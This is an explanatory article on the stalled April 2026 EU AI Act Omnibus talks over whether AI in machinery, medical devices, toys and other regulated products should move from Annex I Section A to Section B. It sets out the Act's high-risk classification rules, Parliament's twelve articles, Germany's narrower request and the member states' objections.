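# The dispute over exempting regulated products that stalled the EU AI Act Omnibus talks of 28 April 2026

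## How the AI Act treats AI inside regulated products

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties begin later, in stages. On 28 April 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments legislate, discussed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI for about twelve hours without reaching a deal. They disagreed mainly about products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as machinery, medical devices and toys. Parliament wanted to exempt the AI inside those products from the Act's direct requirements, and the Council would not agree. The two sides reached a deal on 7 May.

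Legally, Parliament's demand was to move entries from one section of an annex to the other. The effect of such a move depends on how the Act classifies AI systems.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The Act places few or no duties on most AI systems. It bans a handful of practices and places its heaviest continuing duties on high-risk systems. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must manage its risks throughout its life and train it on relevant and sufficiently representative data. The provider must also keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give users proper instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Articles 8 to 15 set out these high-risk requirements.

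An AI system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists such uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. Software that ranks job applicants is on the list, whatever device it runs on. Under Article 6(3), a provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk. The provider must record that judgement, and the exception does not cover systems that profile people.

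The other route, in Article 6(1), runs through products and has no such exit. It sets two conditions, and an AI system is high-risk only if it meets both:

1. The AI is meant to serve as a safety component of a product that falls under one of the laws in Annex I, or the AI is itself such a product.
2. That product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment under its own law before it goes on sale or into use.

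A conformity assessment checks that a product meets its legal requirements. For many products, the manufacturer does this check alone. A third-party assessment involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to test and certify products. The second condition therefore relies on a judgement already made in older law. If legislators considered a type of product risky enough to need an outside check, its AI may be high-risk too.

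AI can be high-risk under the AI Act while the device around it is only medium-risk under its own law. Recital 51 of the AI Act acknowledges this, because medical-device law requires outside assessment for medium-risk devices as well as high-risk ones. High-risk status also does not automatically oblige a manufacturer to hire a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers choose a procedure that relies on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that create a legal presumption of compliance. Legislators confirmed in a recital to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus as adopted, that manufacturers keep this choice when the product contains high-risk AI. The choice fits a little awkwardly with a test based on whether the law requires outside assessment, and the need for such a recital suggests that the 2024 wording had left room for doubt.

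The first condition has caused more trouble, because much depends on the meaning of "safety component". Article 3(14) defines it as a component that either "fulfils a safety function" or whose failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The 2024 text did not explain what a safety function was, and the Commission had to issue guidelines on classification for companies by early February 2026. It published a draft only on 19 May, three weeks after the April talks had failed, so the negotiators argued over the reach of the definition without an official explanation of it.

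Under that draft, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system meets the first half of the definition, fulfilling a safety function, if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The adopted Omnibus wrote much the same reading into the definition itself. A system with no such purpose can still qualify under the second half because of the harm it could do. The Commission's example is AI that tunes a household gas appliance to burn fuel efficiently. Efficiency is not a safety function, but the AI is a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. AI that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, since the worst outcome is a cold house or a larger bill.

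The European Commission acknowledges in the general part of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are still the best evidence of how regulators would read the test.

### A robot arm that stops for people

A robot arm on a factory floor might have a camera that feeds an AI system trained to recognise people. When somebody comes within reach, the system stops the arm. The AI is there to prevent injury, so it fulfils a safety function. The European Commission gives triggering a safe stop in dangerous conditions as an example of a safety function. The AI would also qualify under the second half of the definition, because if it fails to detect a person, the arm keeps moving and could injure them.

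The second condition depends on the machinery law. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the 2023 Machinery Regulation, third-party assessment is compulsory for six categories of machinery with a higher risk factor. One category is safety components with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. It is debatable whether that phrase covers a detector that stops learning before it leaves the factory. If it covers the detector in this example, the detector meets both conditions and is high-risk under Article 6(1). An old-fashioned light barrier, which cuts the power when something breaks the beam, does the same job but is not AI under the Act because it follows rules that engineers wrote by hand.

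The same arm might have a second AI system that monitors the motors and predicts when a bearing will need replacing, so that the factory can plan its downtime. If a wrong prediction causes nothing worse than an unplanned stoppage, this system neither serves safety nor endangers anyone. It therefore fails the first condition, and the high-risk requirements do not apply to it, even though it is in the same regulated machine as the detector.

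Some predictive maintenance systems could be safety components, however, because the Commission's draft treats detecting wear as a safety function when the part is safety-related or its failure could hurt people. An AI system that predicts when the arm's brakes will wear out could therefore qualify, even though the one that monitors the bearing does not. Manufacturers have to assess each function of each machine.

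### Section A and Section B

The robot's detector is high-risk, but what its maker must do about that depends on which half of Annex I contains the machinery law. In Section A the European Union placed twelve product laws, which cover:

- machinery
- toys
- recreational craft and personal watercraft
- lifts
- equipment for use in explosive atmospheres
- radio equipment
- pressure equipment
- cableways
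- personal protective equipment
- appliances that burn gas
- medical devices
- in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples taken from the body

For these products, the AI Act and the product law apply together. The robot's maker must satisfy the machinery law for the whole machine and the high-risk requirements for the detector. Article 8(2) allows the maker to include the Act's testing and paperwork in procedures that the product law already requires, but the maker must still meet every requirement. One of the main disputes in 2026 was over how much duplication this leaves.

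Section B contains eight laws, nearly all of them about transport. Two deal with motor vehicles and their trailers. The others deal with two- and three-wheeled vehicles, farm and forestry vehicles, marine equipment, railways, aviation security, and civil aviation in so far as it concerns drones. AI in these products can be high-risk by the same two conditions. Article 2(2) then switches off almost everything that would normally follow. In the 2024 text, only these provisions reach such a system:

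- Article 6(1), the classification test itself
- Articles 102 to 109, which amend the eight Section B laws
- Article 112, on the Commission's periodic reviews of the Act
- Article 57, on supervised test environments known as regulatory sandboxes, and then only to the extent that the product law has already absorbed the high-risk requirements

None of these places a duty on a manufacturer. The high-risk requirements reach a car or a train only through Articles 102 to 109, each of which inserts a short instruction to the Commission into one of the Section B laws. Under most of these laws, the Commission fills in technical detail by adopting delegated acts, which Parliament and the Council can veto, and implementing acts, which they cannot. When it writes such rules about AI safety components, it must take the high-risk requirements into account. A car maker therefore has nothing to comply with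 until the Commission has written a rule under the vehicle law, and the car maker then complies with that rule rather than the AI Act.

Under Articles 102 to 109, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account but need not copy them, and it has no deadline to act. The articles don't cover the Act's further obligations for providers, such as running a quality management system. Two years later, the transfer had still largely not happened. The European Union wrote in a recital to the adopted Omnibus that the Section B laws "will, in due course" incorporate corresponding requirements.

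If legislators moved the machinery law from Section A to Section B and did nothing else, the robot's detector would still be classified as high-risk, but its maker would not have to meet the AI Act's requirements until the Commission wrote them into machinery rules. The maker would still have to meet the machinery law's own safety requirements, though how far those would make up for the missing AI Act requirements is a separate question. Software that evaluates the performance of the workers around the robot would keep its full set of duties under the AI Act, because it is high-risk under Annex III and Article 2(2) covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1).

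The 2024 Act drew the line here because the laws in Section A have the same design as the AI Act, which the EU calls the New Legislative Framework. Under this framework, the law states essential safety requirements in general terms, harmonised standards supply the detail, and the manufacturer demonstrates conformity, with a notified body where the law requires one. Legislators could therefore apply the AI Act alongside the Section A laws without redesigning either. In recital 64 they relied on the framework's general rule that more than one law may apply to one product. They also reasoned that machinery or medical devices containing AI might present risks that their own laws do not address. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, similarly says that existing legislation in general gives some protection but not enough against the particular problems of AI.

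Section B laws come from older and more self-contained systems. A new type of car, for instance, needs approval from a public authority before it can go on sale. In recital 49, legislators explained that they wanted to bring the high-risk requirements into these sectors without interfering with the existing authorities, assessments and enforcement.

The Act does not sort products between the two sections by how dangerous they are. A car is more likely to kill someone than a toy is, yet toys are in the section where the Act applies directly and cars are not. In the later dispute, supporters of moving machinery to Section B can point out that the EU already trusts sectoral law with cars and drones. Opponents can reply that Section B was made for a different kind of law, and that the reason for putting cars there does not apply to lifts or medical devices.

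### The Omnibus and its dates

None of these rules had begun to apply to products when the Commission reopened the Act on 19 November 2025, mostly for practical reasons. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026), reports that member states were late in designating the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act depends on, and that the harmonised standards for high-risk AI did not yet exist. This left companies without the tools to meet the deadline. The Commission estimated that its amendments as a whole could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, including €68 million to €204 million from changing the timetable for high-risk systems. It made no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

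The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules start a set time after it had confirmed that standards or other aids were available, with final dates in case they never were. Parliament and the Council both preferred certainty, so they made those final dates the new fixed start dates.

| | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Agreed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | Six months after confirmation, and 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
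| AI in products, under Article 6(1) | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation, and 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The dates in the first column explain much of the pressure in April 2026. Unless the Omnibus became law before 2 August, the high-risk rules would take effect that day for hiring software, credit scoring and the other Annex III systems. AI in products had another year in any case. The dispute over AI in products was therefore delaying relief for the Annex III systems, which faced the earlier deadline.

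If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new requirements start to apply, it may keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The European Union made this explicit in the adopted Omnibus. Postponing the requirements by a year therefore also allows another year's new models onto the market under the old rules, and some of them may stay on sale for a long time.

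The Commission had proposed very little on Annex I itself, and did not ask to move any product law from Section A to Section B. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, a law firm's comparison of the proposal with the existing text, shows that the proposal added a new Article 60a and the existing Article 111 to the list of provisions that apply to Section B products. Article 60a, as later adopted, concerns the testing of such products in real-world conditions, and Article 111 deals with systems already on the market. The Commission also proposed a single application procedure for bodies that want to assess conformity under both the AI Act and a Section A law, and a minor correction to the aviation law so that it would cover the high-risk requirements consistently.

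Parliament's text moved all of Section A into Section B, while the Council's text did not address the matter, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm A&O Shearman from when the talks opened. The Council had adopted its mandate on 13 March and Parliament its position on 26 March, so the negotiators had only about a month to discuss a change that the Commission had not proposed and whose effects it had not estimated.

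The talks took place in a trilogue, a closed negotiation in which teams from Parliament, the Council and the Commission try to settle the final text of an EU law. Parliament's team negotiates from the position its members voted for, and the Council's from a mandate the governments agreed. The result becomes law only if both institutions then approve it. Cyprus, which held the Council's rotating Presidency in the first half of 2026, negotiated for the member states. A&O Shearman expected a deal at the political meeting on 28 April, which would have left May and June for the formal approvals and July for publication, just before the August deadline.

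## The case for exempting products that already have safety laws

Parliament's negotiators went into the April talks with a mandate to empty Section A of Annex I. Supporters of that clause wanted to apply the rules for AI in machines, medical devices and toys through the product laws manufacturers already follow, and Parliament attached provisions intended to do this. The case for the transfer depends a good deal on whether those provisions would have worked.

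### What Parliament asked for

The negotiators' working table, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives each institution's wording in its own column. Parliament's text deletes Section A and moves all its laws to the end of Section B. The twelve laws take up thirteen new entries because Parliament listed both the old Machinery Directive and the 2023 regulation that replaces it.

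Parliament argued in a new recital that applying a product law alongside the AI Act's high-risk requirements might produce overlaps. These could create legal uncertainty, raise costs and put companies at a competitive disadvantage "without providing additional benefits for the protection of health, safety or fundamental rights". Parliament therefore wanted each product law's assessment procedures and safety requirements to remain the primary framework, and legislators to close any remaining gaps in the product laws themselves. The overlaps and their effects were still predictions, since no manufacturer had yet had to comply with both sets of rules.

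The transfer alone would have left the robot arm's person detector without AI-specific requirements until the Commission wrote some into machinery law. Parliament tried to prevent this by adding twelve nearly identical articles, one for each product law. Each provides that the relevant high-risk requirements "shall be deemed to constitute essential health and safety requirements" under the product law. The detector's maker would therefore still have to manage its risks, document it and allow for human oversight, but under machinery law.

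The same articles would have let the Commission amend the essential requirements by delegated act, for example to address emerging risks. Parliament limited this power for high-risk AI, where the Commission would have to take account of the AI Act's requirements and could not go beyond them. Parliament also wanted the Commission to consult authorities, notified bodies, civil society and industry first.

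These twelve articles make the proposal different from the existing treatment of cars. But the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note of 17 April to the member states' ambassadors, warned that the transfer would leave the sectors "largely exempted from the high-risk rules" for the foreseeable future. Supporters could reasonably reply that this warning describes the transfer without the twelve articles.

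That reply has limits, because the articles carry over only the AI Act's requirements for the AI system itself, in Articles 8 to 15. The provider's other duties, such as running a quality management system, monitoring the system after sale and reporting serious incidents, would apply only where a product law has its own version. The word "relevant" also leaves some doubt about which requirements a given manufacturer would have to meet.

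Another problem is that some of the laws do not bind companies directly. Machinery, toys and medical devices are covered by EU regulations, which do, but five of the twelve laws, including those on lifts, radio equipment and pressure equipment, are directives, which member states must write into national law before companies have to follow them. The new requirements for lifts would therefore have reached manufacturers only after further legislation in each country.

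Parliament also wanted fewer AI systems in products to count as high-risk. Under its version of Article 6(1), an AI safety component would be high-risk only if the product or the AI system needed it to comply with EU safety requirements. Functions intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or non-safety quality control would not count as safety functions unless their failure directly created risks to health or safety.

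Under the first of these changes, the robot arm's AI detector would probably no longer be high-risk if an ordinary light barrier already made the arm safe enough to comply and the manufacturer added the detector as an extra layer. That result is defensible, because a manufacturer who adds a second safeguard should not face more paperwork than one who stops at the first. But people who work beside the arm may come to rely on the second safeguard too.

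The narrower test would also have reduced the effect of the twelve articles, since they apply only to AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1). Parliament was therefore asking both to remove some AI systems from the high-risk category and to regulate those that remained under product law.

### How the clause entered the mandate

Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees shared the bill, and each had a rapporteur, the member who leads the work on it. One was Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Parliament's largest group. The other was Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal group Renew Europe.

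The two rapporteurs' first draft made only minor changes to the Commission's proposal, according to *Revision of AI Act*, a report by the Brussels news service Agence Europe. According to another of its reports, *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*, the draft contained only what the rapporteurs had been able to agree on, and shadow rapporteurs, who follow a bill for the other political groups, were expected to add more. Moving twelve product laws would hardly be a minor change, so that clause most likely came in with the later amendments or in the negotiations over them, which were nearly complete by 11 March.

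The committees included the exemption in the text they adopted on 18 March. Lawyers at Covington, on the firm's blog Inside Privacy (2026), called it one of the most structurally significant changes in the Omnibus and expected assessment under product law to become the main route to compliance.

The EPP was the most visible supporter of the transfer, but not the only one. Six days before the talks, two German shadow rapporteurs, Axel Voss of the CDU (EPP) and Svenja Hahn of the FDP (Renew Europe), argued for it in *Simplifying AI without reducing protection* (Hahn and Voss, 2026). Just after the talks failed, Kim van Sparrentak, an opponent who followed the file for the Greens, called events "a German EPP coup together with the far right" (Bracy, *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*). Hahn's support shows that at least some liberals also wanted the transfer, but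 it does not rule out support from parties to the right of the EPP.

The recorded votes do not show which groups wanted the transfer, because members voted on the whole text, which also postponed the high-risk rules and banned apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. The committees approved their report by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. On 26 March the full Parliament adopted the mandate by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. With so few members against, the 569 almost certainly included some who disliked the transfer but wanted the rest of the text.

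Some members may not have noticed how much was at stake in the clause. Before the plenary vote, Parliament's research service published a one-page note, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), which covered the clause in half a sentence. Niestadt wrote that the committees' report would lighten the burden for AI in products already subject to sector-specific rules, but she did not mention Annex I. After the vote, Parliament's official summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, described the change as "flexibility" and said that AI Act obligations could be less stringent for products such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys.

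The clause was still binding on Parliament's negotiators. After the talks failed, Kokalari told reporters that Parliament had voted for a strong mandate to simplify the AI Act, and that the Council needed to show it was "serious about cutting bureaucracy and overlapping regulations for European AI". The vote is good evidence that Parliament wanted simplification, but much weaker evidence that a majority would have insisted on this clause.

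### The argument for relying on product law

Hahn and Voss rejected the charge that the transfer attacked consumer or worker protection. They presented it as a response to international competition, in which they said layers of regulation were weakening Europe. Some steps in the full argument support a wider transfer than others.

The argument for an exemption is that judging whether AI is safe enough requires knowledge of the product it is used in. The AI Act's high-risk requirements have to be general because they cover software that marks exams as well as AI that stops a lift. They ask for a suitable level of accuracy, for example, but what is suitable for a system that detects people near a robot arm depends on how fast the arm moves, how heavy it is and how long it takes to stop. A detector that occasionally misses a person may be tolerable where a fence already keeps people out, but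 unacceptable on an open factory floor. Specialists who assess machines under machinery law are used to making such judgements. The same reasoning explains why Parliament wanted the Commission to consider each sector's context before writing further AI rules into that sector's law.

Opponents can object that experts in machines may not know enough about AI. Someone who can judge a brake, for example, may not know how to judge whether a set of training images includes enough people in wheelchairs. Supporters have to assume that product specialists can learn enough about AI, or hire people who know it, more easily than AI specialists can learn about a dozen kinds of product. That seems plausible for a large notified body with software engineers on its staff, but less obvious for a small one.

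Supporters say one assessment under one law should be enough if the specialists are competent. Section A already combines the assessments, as Inside Privacy explains, but a manufacturer still has to follow two laws, each with its own definitions, standards and guidance. A change in either law can force a change in the product or its paperwork. A spokesperson for Siemens, the German industrial group, called on the EU to keep its promise of "stopping double regulation".

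Oliver Belitz of the law firm Bird & Bird wrote in Conventus Law (2026) that the dispute would decide whether companies faced one assessment regime or two, and whether notified bodies working under the product laws could also check compliance with the AI Act. Who could do these checks mattered in practice because the designation of assessment bodies for AI had been delayed. If the high-risk requirements had become part of machinery law, a body designated under that law could have checked them along with the law's other requirements.

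Parliament's mandate accordingly deleted the Commission's single application procedure for assessment bodies, which would have had no purpose once Section A was empty.

Parliament added to a recital that 99.8% of companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, most of them very small. Much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on how many units a company sells, because the technical file for a new machine takes about as much work for thirty machines as for thirty thousand. A large group can spread that cost over many sales and keep a department for regulatory questions, but a family firm that builds packaging machines to order can't, and it may decide to leave AI out of its machines.

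The reasoning is sound, but the figure does little to support it, because it includes every small business in the EU, even bakeries and hairdressers, and does not show how many make regulated products with high-risk AI. There were also other ways to help small companies. Parliament's own mandate kept a simplified form of technical documentation for small and medium-sized companies and extended it to slightly larger ones. Those measures reduce the work of complying with the AI Act, while the transfer would have spared small companies from learning the Act's separate procedures at all.

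Finally, supporters of the transfer applied the EU's wider concern about competitiveness to manufacturing. In October 2024, EU leaders had called for work on the weaknesses described in two reports by former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta's on the single market and Mario Draghi's on competitiveness. The Commission presented the Omnibus as part of its response. Supporters argued that Europe's best opportunity in AI lies in the machines and equipment its companies already build well, so extra rules for AI in products fall on the part of the economy where Europe has most to gain.

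Industry made the same case. After the talks failed, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director general of the technology industry association DigitalEurope, welcomed the delay as another chance for the EU to get the law right. Her association estimated the avoidable compliance costs at up to €31 billion, and she backed efforts by Parliament and Germany to simplify the rules for "Europe's industrial sectors".

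If the twelve articles had worked as Parliament intended, manufacturers would still have had to meet most of the requirements that protect people from faulty AI. Defenders of Section A would then need to explain what the AI Act's separate duties and procedures add that product law could not. If the articles had left too much out or applied to some manufacturers late, the exemption would have reduced protection, and its supporters would have to justify that on grounds of cost and competitiveness.

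### Germany's narrower request

Shortly before the talks, Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised at the Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair, to free industrial AI from what he called the "restrictive framework of AI regulation", according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). Merz also argued, as Bracy reports, that sectoral rules already applied to many of the products concerned.

Germany was asking for less than Parliament, although Merz's promise sounded similar to Parliament's demand and commentators often treated the two as one. Conventus Law, for example, described Parliament's position as moving "some or all" of the products and added that Germany backed it. On 30 April, two days after the talks began, Markus Richter, state secretary at the German digital ministry, told an informal meeting of ministers in Cyprus that industrial regulation should move out of Section A and that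 the rest should stay. Agence Europe's *AI omnibus* reports that he called for a good compromise between reducing bureaucracy and keeping the rules clear.

Council papers also suggest that Germany was not asking to move all twelve laws, since by 17 April the Presidency had found no support for this among the member states. The most far-reaching option the Presidency then put to the ambassadors included moving some laws, with machinery as the example, which is close to what Richter described.

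Richter's formula doesn't fully settle which products count as industrial. Machinery clearly does, unlike toys, but pressure equipment and lifts could be classed either way. Radio equipment is harder still to classify, because a robot arm with a wireless connection may fall under both the radio law and the machinery law. Moving only the machinery law out of Section A might therefore not free the arm's manufacturer from that section altogether. The Presidency seems to have seen a related problem, since two of its options would have clarified which risks count under these two laws specifically.

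The supporters of a transfer disagreed about medical devices and toys. Parliament would have moved both, under the same twelve articles and with no special conditions for products used by patients or children. Germany would have left toys where they were and, on the most natural reading of Richter's words, medical devices too. DigitalEurope praised both Parliament and Germany without choosing between their positions.

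The two sides disagreed because they relied on different reasons. If the problem is that two laws regulate the same product, it affects ventilator makers as much as metal press makers, and there is no good reason to exempt only machinery. The argument from specialist knowledge may even be stronger for medical devices, whose assessors already deal with software and clinical evidence. If the aim is to help European manufacturing compete in AI, machinery is the obvious place to start, and exempting toys would add very little. Germany's request therefore makes more sense as industrial policy than as a cure for double regulation. It was also easier for governments to support, because they would not have to defend lighter rules for AI in toys.

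## The case for keeping AI in products under the AI Act

Almost no government supported Parliament's demand. On 22 April 2026 the Presidency put it to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors that sets the Presidency's negotiating mandate. In the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026), a note written two days after the April talks, the Presidency reported "near unanimous opposition" to moving all or some of the product laws from Section A to Section B. "Some" covers Germany's narrower request as well. The Presidency still asked the ambassadors in the same note whether they could accept moving the machinery law alone if Parliament needed a further concession.

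### What the governments wanted

Agence Europe's *European Commission confident of agreement between EU Council and European Parliament* names Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary among the opponents. The list must be incomplete, since seven of 27 governments fall far short of near unanimity. Germany was the visible exception, and some member states later complained that it had not worked with them early enough, according to Euronews' *Imperfect AI omnibus arrives, all eyes turn to digital omnibus* (2026).

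On 9 April the industry group DigitalEurope published a point-by-point answer to critics of the transfer. Its *Q&A* (2026) listed economy ministries in France, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Finland and Poland as open to the transfer or to "related simplification approaches". That phrase could cover almost anything, and an economy ministry does not decide a country's position alone. Spain is also on Agence Europe's list of opponents.

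Governments' positions had been less settled in February, when 21 of them sent written comments on a Presidency draft. Finland raised the transfer, which Orgalim, an association of European technology industries, had proposed. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Finland wrote that moving the laws, or loosening Section A to allow for justified differences between sectors, could cut unnecessary administration while preserving essential safety requirements. It added that either change would shift the emphasis away from general rules and therefore needed discussion. Denmark wanted the Omnibus to remain mainly a targeted extension of deadlines.

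At that stage, Germany proposed a lex specialis rule rather than a transfer. Under such a rule, a specific law takes precedence over a general one. If a product law addressed an AI Act requirement in a specific provision "with the same objective", a manufacturer who met that provision would count as having met the AI Act requirement too. Where the product law had no such provision, the AI Act would still apply. For the robot arm's person detector, the machinery law's risk assessment might have replaced the AI Act's, but the AI Act's rules on training data would probably still have applied, because the machinery law has no obvious counterpart. Germany also said it was still examining the consequences for industrial companies after recent questions from industry. On 9 April, DigitalEurope still described Germany's position as lex specialis, so Germany seems to have moved towards a transfer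 of industrial products only in the last weeks before the talks.

Spain supported the German idea on the condition that the product law set out the requirement in at least as much detail as the AI Act does. That condition makes the test much harder to pass. Nearly every safety law is meant to keep people safe, so most would pass a test based on objectives, but few product laws contain anything as detailed as the AI Act's provisions on data.

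Spain later joined Denmark and Slovenia in an informal position paper against both the transfer and a broad lex specialis rule. *Simplification Without Deregulation* is undated, but it cites the Council's mandate, so it was written after 13 March. It also proposes a "bridge" between AI standards and product standards, in nearly the same words that the Presidency used for one of its options on 17 April. The paper most likely came first and shaped that option.

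The three governments accepted that companies faced unnecessary burdens. They supported a single application for bodies that assess conformity, joint guidelines from the Commission and sectoral authorities, and narrow amendments wherever someone could identify actual duplication. They rejected any automatic presumption that two laws are equivalent.

Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, made the same distinction at the ministers' meeting in Cyprus on 30 April. He said Spain favoured "simplification, but not deregulation" and did not want to go back on the AI Act. On this view, simplification reduces the work of showing that a product meets a requirement, while deregulation removes the requirement. DigitalEurope accepted the distinction but classed the transfer as simplification, because in its view the change was procedural and left every high-risk obligation in place. That overstated what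 Parliament's text preserved, since the text left out several of the provider's duties. However, the governments' paper omits Parliament's twelve articles.

The Presidency gave the Council's collective reasons in two notes. In the first, dated 17 April, it called the transfer a radical change to the Act's regulatory architecture and predicted inconsistent governance, legal fragmentation and less legal certainty across sectors. In the second, dated 30 April, it added that keeping the Act's general approach would avoid delaying the Act's application and further delaying harmonised standards.

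Governments had begun to deal with overlap before Parliament voted. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (6 March 2026) describes a new recital on how the AI Act and the Section A laws fit together, and a new duty on the Commission to help companies comply with both at the least cost. The Presidency treated overlap as a problem of unclear instructions that guidance could solve, and it expanded this approach into a six-part offer during the April talks.

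### Opponents inside Parliament

Parliament's negotiators were divided. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the original Act, warned that "a complete sectoral shift" would break the Act's general framework into "twelve separate compliance logics", as Bracy reports. His objection to a complete shift left him room to accept a smaller one, and he wanted Parliament to explore alternatives with the Council.

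The Greens stressed fairness to companies that had prepared for the AI Act. After the talks failed, Kim van Sparrentak said that European companies which cared about safety and "did their homework" now faced regulatory chaos. She was referring to the missed deal and the August deadline, but her point also applies to the transfer. A manufacturer that had hired staff and built its procedures around the AI Act would have had to rework at least some of those procedures for its own product law, while a competitor that had waited would have lost nothing.

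Michael McNamara was in the most awkward position, as one of the two rapporteurs negotiating for the clause. Ashley Casovan wrote in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that he saw the logic of reducing overlapping obligations but warned that moving AI rules into sectoral law could prove "deregulatory rather than simplifying". His group, Renew Europe, was split. Hahn had proposed the transfer in her own amendments, as had Voss and Kokalari for the EPP.

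McNamara was one of the two people presenting Parliament's demand to the Council. He still had to represent Parliament's vote, but his doubts show that he agreed with part of the Council's answer.

### One set of rules for many products

To illustrate Benifei's warning, suppose a company trains a system to recognise people in camera images and sells versions for robot arms, lift doors and patient hoists. Where these versions are high-risk, the AI Act sets the same requirements for all three. The company can learn one set of definitions, build one quality management system and reuse much of its evidence about training data and accuracy, though each product law adds its own requirements. If the AI requirements were in three separate product laws instead, the company would have to follow three sets of them and check each for changes. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain therefore saw the general framework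 as a competitive asset for European businesses that work across sectors.

At the start, the three texts would have been almost identical. Parliament's twelve articles all referred back to the same requirements in the AI Act, so the twelve logics were a prediction about how the rules would develop. The rules could have diverged if the Commission had amended the essential requirements of each product law separately. Member states would also have written their own versions for the five directives. Different assessment bodies and authorities would then have interpreted each version, each listening to its own industry.

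DigitalEurope replied that Parliament had foreseen this, because its text barred the Commission from going beyond the AI Act when writing AI rules for a sector. That limit would have stopped machinery rules from becoming stricter than the Act, but two sectors could still have ended up with different rules below that level, and a supplier to both would have had to learn both sets.

DigitalEurope had a better answer on enforcement. The association reported the Commission's view that sectoral rules would undermine the oversight role of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises parts of the Act. It pointed out that the AI Office deals mainly with general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and that many national authorities already enforce the rules for products. Inconsistent enforcement was therefore a risk under Section A as well. This weakens the argument based on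 central oversight more than the argument based on a common text, because authorities that disagree about one law can at least compare how they read the same words.

DigitalEurope also answered the charge of fragmentation by arguing that a company that makes only industrial robots already faces it, because one robot must satisfy both the machinery law and the AI Act. It overstated this when it wrote that the maker must run two assessment procedures that "cannot be merged into one". Section A already combines them, as DigitalEurope explains later in the same document. Still, a company that sells in only one sector gains little from having uniform rules across sectors.

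The association's comparison with transport is weaker. It wrote that nobody complains that AI in cars or aircraft follows rules inconsistent with the rest of the Act, but the Commission had barely begun to write AI requirements into the transport laws, so there was little to find inconsistent. The association also argued that Section B already contains a law built on the New Legislative Framework, the design that the Section A laws share. It gave marine equipment as the example, but a few lines later it lists marine equipment among the Section B regimes that are not built that way.

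Which arrangement costs less depends on how many companies are like the camera supplier and how many are like the robot maker. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain give no figure for the first group. A joint letter signed in March for the campaign behind the transfer is evidence against their case. Its signatories were 48 industry associations, including those for electronics, medical devices, machinery, agriculture and the car industry. If companies that sell across sectors had valued a single law highly, some of their associations might have defended it. But associations tend to follow their larger members, and a small software supplier may have had little say in what they signed.

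VDMA, the German machinery association, insisted that at least the machinery law should move to Section B, outside the AI Act's direct requirements. But if legislators could not agree on a substantial simplification, it preferred to keep the Act's original provisions, because a halfway solution might create even more confusion. Opponents of the move could take some comfort from that preference.

### The work on standards

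Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act in a joint committee, JTC 21. They missed their April 2025 deadline.

Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the AI standards work at CEN and CENELEC, hoped for no structural changes to the high-risk parts of the Act. In a post that Casovan quotes, he wrote that such changes would "invalidate some of the foundations" of several years' work, without saying which ones. He has an interest in that work, but he also knows well what it depends on.

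Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act as Benifei's policy adviser, explained the problem in *The Pandora box is officially open*, written when the amendments proposing the transfer first appeared. Under the Act as it stood, experts from industry and elsewhere were writing one set of detailed standards for both AI in products and the stand-alone systems in Annex III. After a transfer, those standards would apply only to the Annex III systems. The Commission would have to update twelve product laws one by one and write most of the detail itself. Many of the experts came from regulated industries and brought useful experience. Medical-device companies, for example, already run quality management systems. Caroli doubted that these experts' employers would keep paying for work on standards that no longer applied to their products, and found it strange that industries which had long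 championed standards would give up the chance to write them.

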